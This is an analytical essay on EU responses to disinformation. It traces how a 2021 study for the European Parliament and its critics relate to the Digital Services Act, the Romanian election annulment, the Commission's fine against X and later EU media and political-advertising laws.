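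On this reading, the aim goes beyond that of the DSA proposal. The Commission wanted platforms to find and reduce harm, which a platform could do without making anybody better informed. An ecosystem that promotes democratic values would also have to supply content worth reading. That requires funding for journalism and a way of deciding which sources deserve prominence. It is far from clear who should decide, especially in a country whose government spreads falsehoods itself.

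Three months after the update, its lead author published a sole-authored study for the Parliament, *The fight against disinformation and the right to freedom of expression* (Bayer, 2021). She argued that an information system which competes for attention and runs on personal data creates ideal conditions for disinformation. She recommended reforming that system and regulating platforms' rights and duties when they moderate content. In her view, disinformation interferes with citizens' right to receive accurate information, which she regards as the passive side of freedom of expression. Free speech, usually treated only as a reason against regulation, can therefore also be a reason for it.

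Bayer also reviewed the case law of the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights. The courts protect even false statements of fact, unless they violate other people's rights or concrete public interests such as public health. They consider it more proportionate to limit the spread of disinformation, for example by labelling it or ranking it lower, than to remove or block it. A state might therefore be able to restrict the prime minister's claim about vitamin D, but labelling it would be easier to defend than deleting it. The DSA proposal fitted these principles poorly, because it gave users the strongest procedural rights against removal and much weaker ones against the milder measures that platforms had more reason to use.

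These are conclusions that Bayer, the update's lead author, reached in a separate study, and her six co-authors on the update may not have shared them. They reflect her thinking about platforms in the summer of 2021 but cannot establish what the update recommended.

### Changes since the advice of 2019

The aims of the two studies overlap a great deal. In its summary of the 2019 study, the European Parliament describes recommendations to "tackle this threat" and singles out the role of social media companies. The update's abstract adds the goal of building a structured ecosystem and doesn't single out any industry. This seems to develop the 2019 argument that disinformation is a symptom of deeper problems.

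Newer work on resilience by psychologists and civil society had also strengthened the case for civic education, which the 2019 study had recommended. The immediate steps for the May 2019 elections no longer applied. An abstract leaves out most of what a study recommends, so it can't show whether the update dropped anything else.

The policy setting had changed more clearly than the aims. In December 2020 the European Commission proposed much of what the 2019 study had called for, though many others had called for it too.

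| Advice in 2019 | The Commission's proposals of December 2020 | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate political and issue advertising | Public advertising records in the DSA; a promised law on paid political content | The promised law did not yet exist |
| Use data protection against manipulation | Disclosure of how advertisers target people; a feed without profiling | Platforms could still profile by default |
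| Set obligations for platforms | Risk assessment, audits, access for researchers and fines | Lies from genuine, prominent accounts |
| Strengthen trust in the media | Measures on journalists' safety, abusive lawsuits and media ownership | Few binding duties for governments |
| Improve civic education | Support for media literacy projects | National governments still ran the schools |

By April 2021, merely repeating the 2019 list would have added little. The update's finding about political authority was more useful because the Parliament and the member states' governments were about to negotiate the text of the DSA. They could still make it cover harm to public health and elections even without intentional manipulation. A platform would then have to consider how its own ranking amplified a prime minister's false claim, including when every account involved was real.

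## Objections to the update's approach and the record of EU law since

The Parliament and the member states' governments widened the DSA before they adopted it in October 2022. A very large platform must now assess any actual or foreseeable negative effect of its service on public health, civic debate or elections, even if nobody has manipulated the service. The prime minister's claim about vitamin D, which barely fitted the Commission's draft, clearly belongs in that assessment. People who want platforms to have legal duties saw this as an improvement. Critics who fear for free speech consider it dangerous, and others doubt that companies will change much if they assess their own risks.

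### The update's reception

The evidence that the update led to this change is weak. Bayer presented it to INGE while the Parliament was working on the DSA, and the European Parliament's minutes show that Sandra Kalniete, who drafted INGE's final report, spoke on that item. But the internal market committee led the Parliament's work on the DSA, and none of the 31 footnotes in the European Parliament's *Report on foreign interference in all democratic processes in the European Union* (2022) cites the update. The preamble mentions the studies that INGE requested without naming them. An explanatory statement lists the topics of six, including "mapping and solutions, including regulating the platforms". That description fits the update, but it also fits many other studies.

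Some of the report's language, such as "healthy information ecosystem", resembles the update's abstract. Such language was common in Brussels by 2022, so it doesn't show that the members took anything from Bayer and her co-authors. The report differs from the update on the update's most distinctive finding. The European Parliament attributes interference "overwhelmingly" to Russia and China and says that foreign campaigns contributed to home-grown disinformation, though it also expresses concern that Hungary spreads disinformation to neighbouring countries.

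The critics discussed below wrote about the DSA, the Code of Practice or INGE's work. Their objections apply to the update only where it takes the same approach. *The perils of legally defining disinformation* comes closest to addressing Bayer's work, because it cites the 2019 study among earlier research.

### The case for legal duties

The strongest argument for the legislation that Bayer and her co-authors wanted is that platforms already control what citizens see and, without a law, answer only to their shareholders. A platform can double the audience for a false claim overnight by changing its ranking software, without anyone outside the company knowing why.

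Bayer answered the free-speech objection in her July 2021 study on freedom of expression. She argued that the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect people's rights and to protect those rights against private actors. A company that deletes a lawful post or buries accurate news can restrict expression even though no government has acted. A law that makes the company justify its decisions can therefore increase freedom.

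This is a good answer to anyone who thinks free speech requires the state to do nothing, but a weaker one to the worry that the state will use its new powers badly. Bayer also acknowledged that international courts had not yet dealt with legal questions specific to disinformation, so she had to draw conclusions from cases about other kinds of speech.

Bayer (2025) went further in *Digital Media Regulation within the European Union*, arguing that the state, and to some extent the EU, has a positive obligation to ensure media freedom and pluralism. Holznagel, her co-author on the update, wrote the book's foreword.

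### The fear of censorship by proxy

If a parliament banned falsehoods that are now lawful, courts would probably overturn the ban. Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, fears in *The Regulation of Disinformation in the EU* (2023) that the EU has found a way around this limit. It requires companies to reduce the risks from such speech, and the companies then prohibit it in their terms and enforce those terms against their users. A user whose post is removed has a contractual dispute with a company and no government decision to challenge.

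Peukert also objects that the duties begin too early, because foreseeable harm is enough to trigger them, without proof that a false claim did any damage. The DSA refers to documents for the meaning of disinformation that use the word broadly enough to cover falsehoods shared in good faith and coordinated operations that use true information. The Code exempts satire, reporting errors and clearly identified partisan commentary, but Peukert asks how many errors a news outlet can make before it becomes a source of disinformation.

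Peukert also worries about the DSA's crisis mechanism, which was not in the Commission's draft. In a war or a pandemic, the Commission can require very large platforms to take temporary measures. On a broad reading, it could do so before anyone had established that disinformation was a problem. Regulators may restrict a chemical before they are certain it is harmful, and Peukert warns that the DSA could extend this precautionary principle to public debate.

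During the negotiations, EDRi (2021), a network of digital rights groups, warned against pushing platforms to remove content very quickly just because someone alleged it was illegal. *The perils of legally defining disinformation* explains that a duty to remove illegal content may also enforce overbroad national laws against false news. Under Hungary's law on pandemic falsehoods, for instance, a post about hospital beds could count as illegal content.

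The incentives support these critics. A company risks a dispute with the regulator if it leaves up a harmful post, but usually only a complaint if it deletes a lawful one. Still, the final DSA includes safeguards, several of which Peukert himself describes. Platforms must enforce their terms objectively and proportionately, consider users' freedom of expression and reverse unfounded decisions. They must also treat harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk.

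The courts may offer another safeguard. Peukert notes that in April 2022 the EU's Court of Justice treated the blocking of lawful uploads as a direct consequence of an EU copyright law. If the Court took the same view of the DSA, the EU would be accountable for lawful speech that platforms removed in order to comply.

### The fear that companies stay in charge

Other critics think the duties are too light. A platform writes its own terms, assesses its own risks, chooses the remedies and pays the auditor. *The Role of the European Union in Protecting Democracy through Legislation* describes platforms as the ultimate arbiters of the content they host and considers concern about the privatisation of censorship valid. *Self-regulation 2.0* argues that the reforms meant to end self-regulation are vaguely framed and fail to address critical issues.

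Twitter (now X) had cooperated voluntarily for years, but Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and withdrew it from the Code the following May. Bayer writes that the withdrawal "substantially weakens" the DSA's system of co-regulation, in which companies draw up commitments and public authorities supervise them.

EDRi's *Booklet* (2021) introduces a joint report with Access Now and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe. It argues that the danger lies in platforms' manipulative methods, which exploit people's vulnerabilities and sensitive data. Bayer had made much the same criticism that July, so the question is whether risk assessments are enough to change a profitable business model.

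The Left group in the Parliament made a more political argument. In their foreword to *Rhetoric and Reality of Disinformation in the European Union* (Rahtz and Zetsche, 2021), its members on INGE call corporate lobbying, political funding and media ownership the main threat to democracy. They accuse the committee of using the issue of foreign interference to marginalise opponents and advance "stealth censorship". One of them, Clare Daly, repeated much of this in a minority position attached to INGE's report, which the committee had approved by 25 votes to 8. The complaint that INGE ignored domestic power applies much less to the update, which emphasised false statements by domestic leaders.

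Critics of corporate control need an alternative, and a study for the Greens/EFA group in the Parliament explores moderation by communities and users. It accepts, however, that only the loudest people are heard in forums without any moderation. X already lets users attach corrections to posts through its Community Notes, but it shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. WIK finds that such systems reduce the spread of specific false claims but often leave politically controversial ones unmarked. If the prime minister's supporters rejected every note about vitamin D, her followers would probably never see one.

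### Lawful falsehoods under the final DSA

Under the law as adopted, the platform that carries the prime minister's post must consider how its recommender system spreads claims like hers. It can rank them lower, show medical advice beside them, or leave them alone if it can justify doing so. If the platform reduces her post's visibility, it must tell her and give reasons, which the Commission's draft did not require. Platforms need not give reasons when they refuse to act on a report, an omission that *The Role of the European Union* criticises, so the doctors who object to her post still have weaker rights than she does.

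The duties can therefore apply to lawful falsehoods without formally banning them. But hiding a post from almost everyone restricts speech nearly as much as deleting it. The effect on lawful speech depends largely on how the Commission uses its powers.

The critics' best evidence is a letter that the EU commissioner Thierry Breton sent to Musk in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton reminded him of his duties under the DSA and warned about the amplification of harmful content. The Commission said that Breton had not coordinated the letter with his colleagues, and he resigned the next month for other reasons. X received no fine over the interview, but a company can give in to such a warning without any decision that a user could challenge in court.

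The EU imposed its most severe restriction on speech in these years through sanctions law. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the member states' governments banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT France that July. This suggests that governments determined to silence a broadcaster can do so without the DSA.

### The Romanian election of 2024

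Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. Declassified intelligence files described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers who had promoted him. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok eleven days later over its handling of election risks.

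*The Role of the European Union* treats the annulment as a vivid demonstration of disinformation's impact. It does show an impact on institutions, since a court cancelled a national vote, but the ruling did not measure how many votes the campaign had changed. The question of who was behind the campaign also became more complicated when the Romanian news site Snoop reported that a mainstream party had paid for one influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

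TikTok had been subject to the DSA's risk duties for more than a year by then. The duties did not prevent the crisis, which supports critics' doubts that they change much. Supporters can reply that the alternative, a court discarding more than nine million votes, was far worse for free expression. TikTok would have interfered less with voters' rights if it had found the coordinated accounts in October and stopped recommending their videos.

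The 2019 study had described hidden payments and coordinated accounts. Georgescu held no high office, so his case does little to support the update's emphasis on leaders whom citizens already trust.

### What platforms changed

In July 2025 the Code of Practice became a code of conduct under the DSA. Its 2022 version contains 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, and it is now a benchmark for judging whether a platform complies with the law. Signing is still voluntary, but Peukert points out that the Commission can order an uncooperative very large platform to take the same kinds of measures that signatories take by choice. This casts some doubt on Bayer's view that X's departure substantially weakened the system.

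Peukert has the better legal argument, but the practical record is closer to Bayer's view. A company can abandon a promise in a day, while the Commission needs years to establish a breach. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube videos, or use them in ranking.

The Commission's first decision that a very large platform had broken the DSA came on 5 December 2025, two years after it had opened the case. It fined X €120 million for three breaches:

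- the blue checkmark, once a sign that X had verified an account, misled users because anyone could buy it;
- the record of adverts was not transparent enough;
- X did not give researchers adequate access to data.

All three make it harder to find out who is behind a message and how far it spreads, one of the update's main concerns. None involved a finding that X had spread too many falsehoods. The decision therefore gives little support to the fear of censorship, but it doesn't show that the duty to reduce systemic risks works. The Commission took up that duty more directly in January 2026, when it extended its investigation of X to cover risks from the platform's recommender system, including a planned switch to one based on the company's AI model, Grok.

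Political pressure could affect such cases. *The Role of the European Union* warns that the Commission is both a political body and an enforcement authority, so governments may push it to apply or ignore the DSA. Later in December 2025, the United States banned entry by Breton and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Some scholars propose making enforcement more independent, using bodies such as the EU's statistical office as a model. Enarsson concludes that enforcement remains uncertain.

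Even a company that complies fully may not reduce the harm. A company's assessment can show that staff considered a risk, but not that fewer people saw a false claim afterwards. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act study* (2023) introduced a way to test whether platforms' measures against Russian disinformation worked. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) has an annex of studies by independent experts and civil society groups, which readers can compare with the companies' own accounts. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties, 2025) concluded that very large platforms had failed to meaningfully address the risks from influencers who earn money from political content.

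The clearest change in platforms' behaviour came from a different law. Since October 2025, the EU's regulation on political advertising (2024/900) has required political adverts to carry a label and disclose who paid for them. Advertisers may use personal data to target people only with their explicit consent, and may not profile them by sensitive characteristics such as religion. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, citing legal uncertainty. Voters on their services no longer see the frightening hospital adverts, but also miss honest adverts from a new party that nobody follows yet. A prime minister with three million followers loses much less, because she can reach them without paying.

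### Support for reliable information

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, deals more directly with governments. It protects the editorial independence of public broadcasters and requires news outlets to disclose their owners and authorities to distribute state advertising by public, objective criteria. The European Democracy Action Plan had mostly left these matters to recommendations. Hungary asked the Court of Justice in 2024 to annul the Act, which suggests that the Hungarian government expected the Act to have some effect.

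The Act also gives media outlets some protection from platforms. Before a very large platform restricts a recognised outlet's content for breaking the platform's terms, it must explain why and normally allow 24 hours for a reply. This requirement does not apply when the platform is acting on its systemic risk duties under the DSA, where Peukert's concerns are greatest. Platforms also decide whether to accept an outlet's declaration that it is independent, which gives them another power over public debate. They would find this difficult to decide for the anonymous Hungarian news sites in the grey zone.

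In November 2025 the Commission presented the European Democracy Shield, a programme that includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, a network of fact-checkers and more support for independent media. Governments choose whether to take part in the centre. In 2022 the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider a similar body with a wider remit to analyse interference. Like the Action Plan, the Shield imposes few duties of its own, and its value depends on funding and on whether governments cooperate.

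### Which advice became law

The European Parliament's abstract of the update is too general to match to any of these laws, but the 2019 advice is easier to compare. Its call to regulate political and issue advertising corresponds to the 2024 regulation, which also covers paid messages meant to influence legislation. The DSA created the obligations for platforms, and the Media Freedom Act addresses some of the reasons why people distrust the media. Civic education still depends mainly on national governments.
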